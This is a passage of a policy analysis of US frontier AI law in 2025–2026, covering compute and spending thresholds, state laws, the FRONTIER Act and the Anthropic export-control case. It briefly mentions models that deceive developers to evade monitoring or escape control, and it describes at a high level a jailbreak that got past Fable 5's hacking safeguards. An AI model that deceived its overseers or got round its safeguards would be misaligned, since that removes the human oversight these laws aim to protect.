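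Another option is to measure "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the quality of the algorithms. A developer whose algorithms were twice as efficient as those of the reference year would count each operation twice. The idea is sound, but officials would need an agreed rate of improvement. The best recent estimate ranges from onefold to fiftyfold a year, so a company could easily find an expert to support a different figure from the agency's.

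### Capability and spending triggers

A capability trigger applies when a model passes a set score or shows a specified dangerous skill, no matter how its developer trained it. It would catch distilled models and efficiently trained ones, and it fits the reason for regulating better than any count of operations does. The federal government chose a classified capability benchmark for its reviews of American models in 2026. The main drawback of a capability trigger, as with Omaar's 2024 proposal, is that it gives regulators no notice before training.

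Choosing a test is also difficult. A general scale like the one Ho and colleagues built is convenient, and in late 2025 it put the ten best models within about four months of one another, so a cutoff near the top would treat close competitors alike. But it reduces each model to one number. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that involved images. A model that is unusually good at breaking into computers could have an unremarkable overall score. Scores also depend on the prompts, software tools and inference compute that the tester supplies, so two honest laboratories may disagree about whether a model has passed the cutoff.

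Spending triggers are based on how much a company spends, not on the compute used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, includes tests of this kind. The argument for them is strongest where training compute is most misleading. OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total, including experiments, was probably higher. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, published by Epoch, reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went on experiments, and very little of that would appear in the operation count of any released model. By Epoch's estimate, the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so a spending test would have registered growth in a year when the final training compute of its flagship model probably fell.

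Companies also know their budgets in advance, which gives a regulator the early notice that capability tests lack. However, companies have some freedom in how they account for their spending. Epoch's figure of $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024 includes $3 billion for training. The rest is based on press reports of a further $1 billion in amortisation, the yearly share of an earlier purchase. Epoch assumed that OpenAI was spreading the purchase over two years, so it counted $2 billion. If it had assumed four years, the total would have been $7 billion. A law would therefore have to define research spending with some care.

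A spending test would also have to specify which research counts, or a carmaker with a large self-driving programme might have to file reports on bioweapons. It would miss a small company that distilled a powerful model for a few million dollars. Only a test of the finished model would catch that company, and someone would have to know to test it.

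## State laws and bills in Congress, 2025 and 2026

After President Trump revoked the federal reporting order, California and New York put the threshold of 10^26 operations into state law, defining a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above it. Frontier developers must publish information and report serious incidents, but they do not need permission to train or release a model. Members of Congress then used the same definition in their own bills, including one that would override the state laws.

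### What the states require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, on matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks.

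New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to the California law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
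| Revenue test for the heavier duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Safety framework; report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use; protection for whistleblowers | Safety framework; report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours; registration with a new state office |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
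| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

As of December 2026, California's duties are in force, and New York's main ones begin in January 2027. California can fine only large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to publish its report faces no penalty under the Act. Neither state requires developers to report computing clusters or give notice of training runs.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes it as a frontier model safety bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of a later federal bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a closely related statute.

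Utah came close to passing a similar law, HB 286, written by State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill used the 10^26 threshold and placed its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and, for popular chatbots that children might use, a child protection plan. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but that the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February to say it was "categorically opposed". The bill died in the Senate.

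### Compulsory evaluation at the Energy Department

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). Two years earlier they had proposed licensing developers. Their new bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a new testing programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and has long experience of classified work.

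The Department of Energy would test for dangers such as a model escaping human control or an adversary turning it into a weapon. Developers would have to hand over whatever the secretary requested for this purpose, including the model's code, weights and training data. Deploying a covered model without complying would be prohibited, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

The bill would bar developers from deploying a model unless they take part in the programme, but unlike a typical licensing system it does not require a good result. A developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that had performed alarmingly. The government would know about the danger before release but would need some other power to act on it. The Secretary would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within about a year, and that system might include such a power.

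This bill would give officials far more information than SB 53 does, because they would examine the model themselves instead of reading the developer's account of it. It would also create a much greater security risk, because the government and the developer would both hold the model's weights, and a thief could steal them from either.

### The June draft and its successor

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes them as saying that AI policy could last only if both parties wrote it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have required AI developers with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish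 a safety framework and undergo a check by licensed independent auditors every six months. The draft would have placed oversight in the Commerce Department's existing AI testing centre, with $300 million over three years. It also covered schools, research, cybersecurity and the workforce.

The draft was then split up, because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety provisions became a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925.

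The bill would regulate companies "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so it relies on Congress's ordinary power over commerce and avoids the dispute over whether the Defense Production Act authorizes AI reporting requirements. The definition also appears to cover foreign developers that sell to Americans.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modifications. This settles whether separate stages count together, which the 2024 draft rule had left unclear.

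The wording also creates a smaller problem for developers who fine-tune open models. If a university downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with 10^23 more, the resulting model is above the threshold, and somebody could argue that the university has trained a frontier model. The better reading is that it has not, because the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that trained a model "using" the required computing power, and the university used only a thousandth of that amount. A regulation could clarify this.

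The bill adds two higher tiers, each with a financial test. Both tests apply to the company together with its affiliates, cover the preceding 36 months, and are recalculated on the first day of every month.

| Tier | Financial test over 36 months | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Published safety framework; yearly outside audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
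| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research compute alone cost about $14 billion in 2024 and 2025, so OpenAI would easily meet the highest spending test.

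The bill handles some of the difficulties with spending triggers well. It counts a cost when a company pays or incurs it, even if the accounts spread that cost over several years, so a developer could not move to a lower tier by changing its amortisation schedule. A carmaker with a large self-driving budget is not covered unless it also trains a general-purpose model above 10^26 operations. But the bill does not specify how to divide the cost of chips used for both training and serving customers, which could determine the company's tier.

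Requiring both revenue and spending is harder to defend. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier, although a spending test alone would have covered it. It could have one of the most capable models in the country without having to write a safety framework.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, and could raise them but not lower them. In setting them, the official would have to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms keep making smaller models more capable, but if the Under Secretary concluded that some models below 10^26 operations were dangerous, the official would have to return to Congress to include them.

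The restriction does protect small developers from an agency that wants to expand its reach, a common fear about the licensing plans. It could have done so while still allowing a reduction in narrow circumstances, such as after a published test of smaller models.

### A start-up above the compute threshold

A hypothetical start-up in Austin rents 20,000 H100s and uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, a total of 1.1 × 10^26. At 40 per cent of peak speed, this takes about 159 days, or 76 million chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, these runs cost about $190 million. Salaries and failed experiments bring the company's AI spending over three years to $400 million, and it has earned $30 million from customers in that time.

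The start-up is a frontier developer as soon as it begins training, but it meets neither test for the second tier. The bill does not require it to tell the government that the run has started. The Commerce Department might not learn of the model until its release, whereas the 2024 draft rule would have required a notice in the preceding quarter's report.

By release day, the start-up must publish a report giving a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any restrictions. The report must also include the results of catastrophic-risk assessments done under the company's safety framework. But only large frontier developers have to write a framework, so if the start-up has none, it can truthfully report that it did no such assessments.

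Posting the weights online would count as deployment, so a company that releases a model openly would still need to report. The company may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains the redactions and sends the Under Secretary a complete copy. It may not knowingly mislead readers, but a reasonable statement made in good faith is protected even if it proves wrong.

If an intruder copies the model's weights, the start-up must report the theft to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The same deadline applies if the start-up loses control of the model, if the model deceives it to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, or if a catastrophe occurs. When an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the start-up must inform a law-enforcement agency within 24 hours. Ignoring these duties could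 cost it up to $1 million a day.

The start-up would move up a tier if its revenue and AI spending grew enough. If on 1 March its 36-month revenue was $60 million and its 36-month AI spending was $1.2 billion, it would have until 30 May to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register, provided the Act was already a year old. To register, it would file its name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and pay a fee. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current filing, but the bill doesn't let the Under Secretary reject a filing because a model seems dangerous.

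### Licensing the auditors

Under the bill, large frontier developers would hire an outside auditor each year to check that they had followed their own frameworks. A company could pass this audit by following a weak framework, so for very large developers the bill adds an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident such as a biological weapons attack. Nobody has a reliable method for measuring either the benefits or the risk, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, particularly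 if only one expected it to speed up medical research.

Verifiers would need a licence from the Under Secretary. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff. Once hired, a verifier would have access to the developer's records, systems and employees, and would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it was responding to the report's recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to state whether the response was adequate.

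This arrangement reverses the licensing plans of 2023 and 2024, in which the government would have approved developers or their models. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of independent verification, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation. Competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that did poor work. Developers would also benefit because they could release models without waiting for an official's approval.

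A weakness of the bill is that the developer chooses its verifier, so a strict firm might lose business to a lenient one, a familiar problem with financial auditors. To counter this, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer failed to adopt. The threat of revocation is a real deterrent, but revocation may come only after something has gone wrong. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Few firms would take the work without this protection, but it leaves a careless verifier with little to lose except its licence.

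Very large developers might have few verifiers to choose from at first. They would have a year to hire one after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier able to accept work, so the duty to hire one would never begin if no suitable organisation applied for a licence.

The bill also does not clearly require a developer to carry out the verifier's recommendations. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about them, and the Under Secretary can order another assessment, but the bill sets no specific penalty for leaving a known weakness in place. The main compulsory remedy in the July text applies when a catastrophe is already imminent. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies correct such weaknesses early.

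### Emergency orders

A verifier that finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could also use this power without a referral, and it would apply to every frontier developer, including the start-up in Austin.

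The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the Secretary would give the developer notice and a chance to correct the problem, unless the danger left no time. The developer could request a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. A developer could therefore face a suspension of about 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal.

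Courts generally could not review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, although the developer could bring a constitutional challenge immediately. Courts could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violating an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation was wilful.

These powers would let the government stop a laboratory from using a dangerous model on its own computers, while the Senate's 2024 bill would have let it block only a release. But the 2024 bill's office could have acted on risks that a developer had not sufficiently reduced. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must first find that the danger is present or impending, and by then someone may already have copied the weights.

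An order would normally also cover altered versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. It would therefore apply to distilled models that fall far below 10^26 operations. However, it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. Someone abroad who had independently collected the model's answers would be free to continue.

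The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who gave a different reason, such as export control, could argue that the clause did not apply.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

Supporters of a single national standard first tried to block state AI laws before Congress had any federal rules to offer. A provision in the 2025 budget bill would have discouraged such laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported in December that Republican leaders had also given up on adding a ban on such laws to the annual defence bill, after opposition from Democrats and several Republican governors and lawmakers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute summarised the main objection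 as "you can't preempt something with nothing" in Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026).

Trump then acted alone, issuing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold certain federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Roll Call noted that it also called for a legislative proposal that would leave states free to regulate child safety, data-centre infrastructure and their own use of AI. In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws.

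None of these documents could repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the argument of Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that neither the President nor the commission has that authority. He is right that an executive order cannot by itself displace a statute, though the threat of a lawsuit may influence legislators. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court ruled on the suits xAI and the Justice Department had brought against it.

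The June draft would have given the policy a proper legal basis. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, while preserving their general laws and their rules on how people use AI. According to Saxena, Trahan's office expected the draft to displace a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on marking AI-generated content, and to replace the frontier safety laws with federal ones. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) listed two technology trade associations among the draft's supporters and the labour federation AFL-CIO among the groups scrutinising its effect on states.

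The FRONTIER Act is narrower in subject but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting, outside auditing and disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

The sponsors say in their summary that this clause is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the text may not achieve that. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new", since companies had been complying with them before Congress acted. If a court rejected that argument, California might lose the power to enforce its existing requirement months before the federal replacement applied. The bill sets no later date for preemption to begin, so preemption would presumably take effect on enactment, while large developers would have at least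 a year to publish their federal frameworks.

### The arguments over preemption

The industry's case for overriding state AI laws rests mainly on cost and consistency. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives CCIA's estimate that doing so would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because companies would adopt AI faster and pay more tax. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025. It therefore provides little evidence about laws that affect only a handful of frontier developers.

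At a debate in Washington on 1 December 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave an example of conflicting requirements: online-safety laws that make companies verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they may keep. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports his warning that inconsistent rules would weigh most heavily on small businesses. Such conflicts are a nuisance, but the FRONTIER Act would leave this one in place because it preserves state laws protecting children. The differences between the frontier laws are easier to manage. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's and California's deadlines.

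Trump has argued more broadly that China will easily catch up if American companies face 50 different sets of rules. This is a weak objection to disclosure duties that let training continue, as it was to the federal reporting order.

Opponents answer that states act because Congress does not, and that states can correct mistakes faster. Fiefia argued this at the debate and criticised the June draft's freeze, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to the July bill, whose restriction is permanent. He accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, so he and the industry are closer on frontier models than on chatbots or fraud. Earlier in the year, he and 202 other state lawmakers warned that technology companies would use the draft's preemption clause to get state measures struck down in court.

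On 19 November Trahan offered a compromise. Her summary of a revised bill proposes "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. A state that required incident reports within 24 hours could keep its deadline, while the federal deadline of 72 hours would presumably replace California's 15 days.

Some comparisons would be harder because neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act is more protective in every case. California treats a company with $600 million in annual revenue and $900 million of AI development spending over three years as a large developer and requires a safety framework, but the FRONTIER Act would place it in the lowest tier. A company with $100 million in annual revenue and $2 billion of AI spending would not be a large developer in California, but the FRONTIER Act would place it in a higher tier. A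 court would therefore have to compare the laws duty by duty or company by company. The industry would also get less uniformity than it wants, because any state could still add a stricter rule.

Even so, a floor works better with a compute threshold that the agency cannot lower. If better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, a state could cover them while Congress was still debating whether to.

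### Disclosing AI's part in building AI

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act focus on the models a developer releases. But a company may benefit greatly from a model before releasing it, for example by having it write code and run experiments for the next model. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models, but the proposal has no legal force.

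The July bill would require a large frontier developer to send the Under Secretary a quarterly summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless the two agreed on another schedule. The developer would not necessarily have to say how much of its research AI had carried out. Disclosing that could warn officials that development was accelerating before a more capable model appeared, but companies would need a common way to measure it. Counting lines of code, for instance, would show little about whether a person or an AI chose the research problem.

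According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan's revision would widen the duty to report incidents. It would also make developers disclose, and submit to audits of, any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to create its own successors with little human involvement.

### The bills after the midterm elections

In September, Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill in the House Energy and Commerce Committee at the time, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Trahan had not released the full text of her revision by the end of November, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, though she may go ahead without him.

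The elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Lau and colleagues put the margins at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, Keith (2026) expects Frank Pallone of New Jersey to chair the committee that holds the bill. Trahan will then be in the majority, but neither she nor Obernolte had a leadership role on the committee, according to IAPP's account of the June draft, *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

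Bills that have not become law by 3 January 2027 lapse with the current Congress. The FRONTIER Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would then have to be reintroduced, with new numbers and new committee referrals. The latter appears never to have left the Senate Commerce Committee. The June draft was never introduced as a single bill.

A Democratic House could pass Trahan's version without Republican votes. In the Senate, supporters would ordinarily need 60 votes to end debate, four more than the Democrats will hold. Trump could also veto a bill that let stricter state laws survive. Unless Congress passes a bill he will sign, California's law will continue to apply and New York's main duties will start on 1 January.

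## Export controls and pre-release review applied to American models in 2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, but the executive branch intervened in their release in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, and the company switched off two models for every customer, including those in the United States.

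### Executive Order 14409

Most of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) concerns defending computer networks against hackers who use AI. Section 3, which deals with developers, gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order does not set a benchmark score or an amount of compute as the threshold.

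The three departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies, and give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. The 30 days come before those partners receive the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

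An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Companies and some of Trump's own advisers, including David Sacks, had lobbied against it. Sacks called the change to 30 days "a game changer" because a developer could take part without delaying a launch. He also said officials meant the order to apply only to models with a real jump in hacking ability, not to every new version.

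Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as a source of licensing power, but they can still use their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly leaves intact. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic, which was probably consistent with the order's text despite departing from its tone.

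The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks. It also noted that agencies would be collecting sensitive details about the models in federal systems that hackers might target. BIS had faced the same objection when it proposed to receive developers' reports by email.

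### The Anthropic case, 12 to 30 June

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April and drew attention to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. On 9 June it announced Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity work, and Fable 5, a version for general use with safeguards meant to block hacking tasks.

Amazon researchers then found a way around those safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, which Commerce uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for specified items. These letters take effect without a published rule. In August 2022, Commerce used one to stop Nvidia from shipping its best AI chips to China, several weeks before it published the general controls.

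Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's report in Business Standard, which quotes a copy Bloomberg obtained, Anthropic needed an individual licence before it exported, reexported or transferred either model to any country, or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This expressly included deemed exports, which are releases to foreign persons inside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

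Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening but kept its older models available. Its technical staff met officials at Commerce the following Monday. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in Washington.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. In a statement to Fortune (2026), Anthropic described the partners as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". The letter did not mention Fable 5. For a few days, some organisations could therefore use Mythos 5, which had the greater hacking ability, while nobody could use Fable 5, which had the safeguards. This made some sense, because Commerce knew who the partners were but could not know who would sign up for a public service.

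Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying that BIS had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. In a letter seen by Reuters, he attributed the decision to promises by Anthropic. DW reports that Anthropic promised, among other things, to detect and address security problems proactively. Commerce obtained the promises in return for dropping the licence requirement altogether, whereas agencies often attach conditions to the export licences they grant.

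### How a rule about foreigners stopped domestic use

The letter allowed Anthropic to serve Americans, but required it to be sure that a customer was not a foreign person. Export law defines a foreign person as someone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident and does not have protected status as a refugee. An internet address shows roughly where a customer is, and a payment card shows who will pay, but neither shows citizenship. Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve a graduate student from India who logged in from Columbus, but not to serve her American classmate.

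Business accounts made the problem worse. A company may give hundreds of employees access through one account, or build the model into a product that passes on its users' questions. The American company Legion employs developers who work from Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Fortune (2026) reported that the directive also covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees, so it interfered with work inside the laboratory as well as sales.

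Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A single wrong guess could have violated export law, which allows civil penalties even for unintentional violations and up to 20 years in prison for wilful ones. Anthropic could have kept serving a few customers whose staff it had checked, but no public service could have met the requirement that evening.

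Earlier identity rules would not have helped much, because the draft cloud rule of 2024 treated anyone located in the United States as a U.S. person. A provider that fully complied would still not have known which domestic users were foreign under export law. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal controls on users' nationality. If Commerce repeats the tactic, developers may have to collect passports from millions of Americans to show that they are not exporting.

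### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in an article on Mondaq. The first, section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, is a part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) that covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The second, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), concerns foreign military intelligence.

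The government could cite Section 4817, which allows Commerce to impose interim controls and gives the example of informing a person that a licence is required. But these controls are for technologies that the government has already identified through a process that involves several agencies and a public comment period. Public accounts of the letter do not indicate that the government had put these models, or similar ones, through that process. Commerce could answer that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for public comment. That is sensible as policy, but it does not fit the order of steps in the statute very well.

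It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology" under ECRA, which defines the term as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Design files for a jet engine qualify because they contain information needed to make the engine. Mayer Brown points out that the letter names no item for which Mythos or Fable would be necessary. The firm also believes Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered only the weights.

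Section 744.22 lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia. This ground fits the facts better, because an intelligence service would want a tool that finds unknown flaws and writes code to exploit them. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record supports the concern. The letter's scope is harder to justify, because a developer in Toronto who asked Fable 5 to summarise a contract needed the same licence as a Chinese intelligence officer who asked it to break into a power station. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on this basis unprecedented.

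The wide scope has some justification, because covering all foreigners makes evasion harder. Intelligence officers hide their identity and location, so a company that blocked only Chinese and Russian addresses would stop few competent spies. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide licence for almost any useful software, even though the regulation ties the risk to particular countries and users.

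### Whether giving access is an export

Even if a model is controlled technology, a licence requirement applies only when somebody exports or transfers it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is unsettled whether an AI company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and receives a reply.

Suppose the Canadian developer sends a question to a data centre in the United States, where chips run the model and produce an answer that is sent back to Canada. The weights stay in the data centre, and he cannot copy or inspect them. If the controlled item is the model, it has not left the United States.

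BIS had taken that view of remote software for years. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. All three were still on BIS's website in June. Mayer Brown also reads the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that Commerce lacked power over remote access. The opinions are better evidence because companies had built their businesses on what BIS told them, and legislators sometimes propose a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has.

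The government's best reply is that the models' answers do cross the border, and some could contain controlled information. If a foreign user obtains working code for an attack, or an explanation of how to produce a controlled item, the provider has arguably released technology to that user, just as an engineer would by explaining it aloud. Mayer Brown mentions a narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS was targeting the models' offensive output and not claiming authority over AI models in general.

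That argument could justify controls on particular outputs, or on access without safeguards for users who want to write exploits. It does not easily justify requiring a licence for every conversation with Fable 5, since most answers contain nothing that export law controls. The argument is therefore stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, which the public was using.

Legion's complaint argued that no existing export classification covers access to models in the cloud and, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), that the directive exceeded ECRA and other statutes. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company wanted the judge to vacate the order and would also seek an injunction. Congress exempted decisions under ECRA, unlike most federal rules, from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger must generally argue that Commerce acted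 outside its powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and no court appears to have decided whether access is an export.

### Anthropic's objections and the government's reasons

Anthropic complied but disputed the decision on the day it received the letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

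Anthropic added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. If that is right, the shutdown denied foreign attackers very little. But this is Anthropic's own assessment of evidence the government has not published, and the company made it while preparing to go public at a valuation above $900 billion. It also only partly answers the main worry, that someone who gets past the safeguards to find easy flaws may be able to use the same method to find harder ones, where the underlying model is much better than its rivals. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that did this.

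Anthropic also objected more broadly to the standard. Testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The company thought that no developer could probably make a model perfectly resistant, so a government that recalled models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. This argument is persuasive as long as a successful bypass does little damage, but less so as models improve, because a narrow bypass of a more dangerous model can be dangerous.

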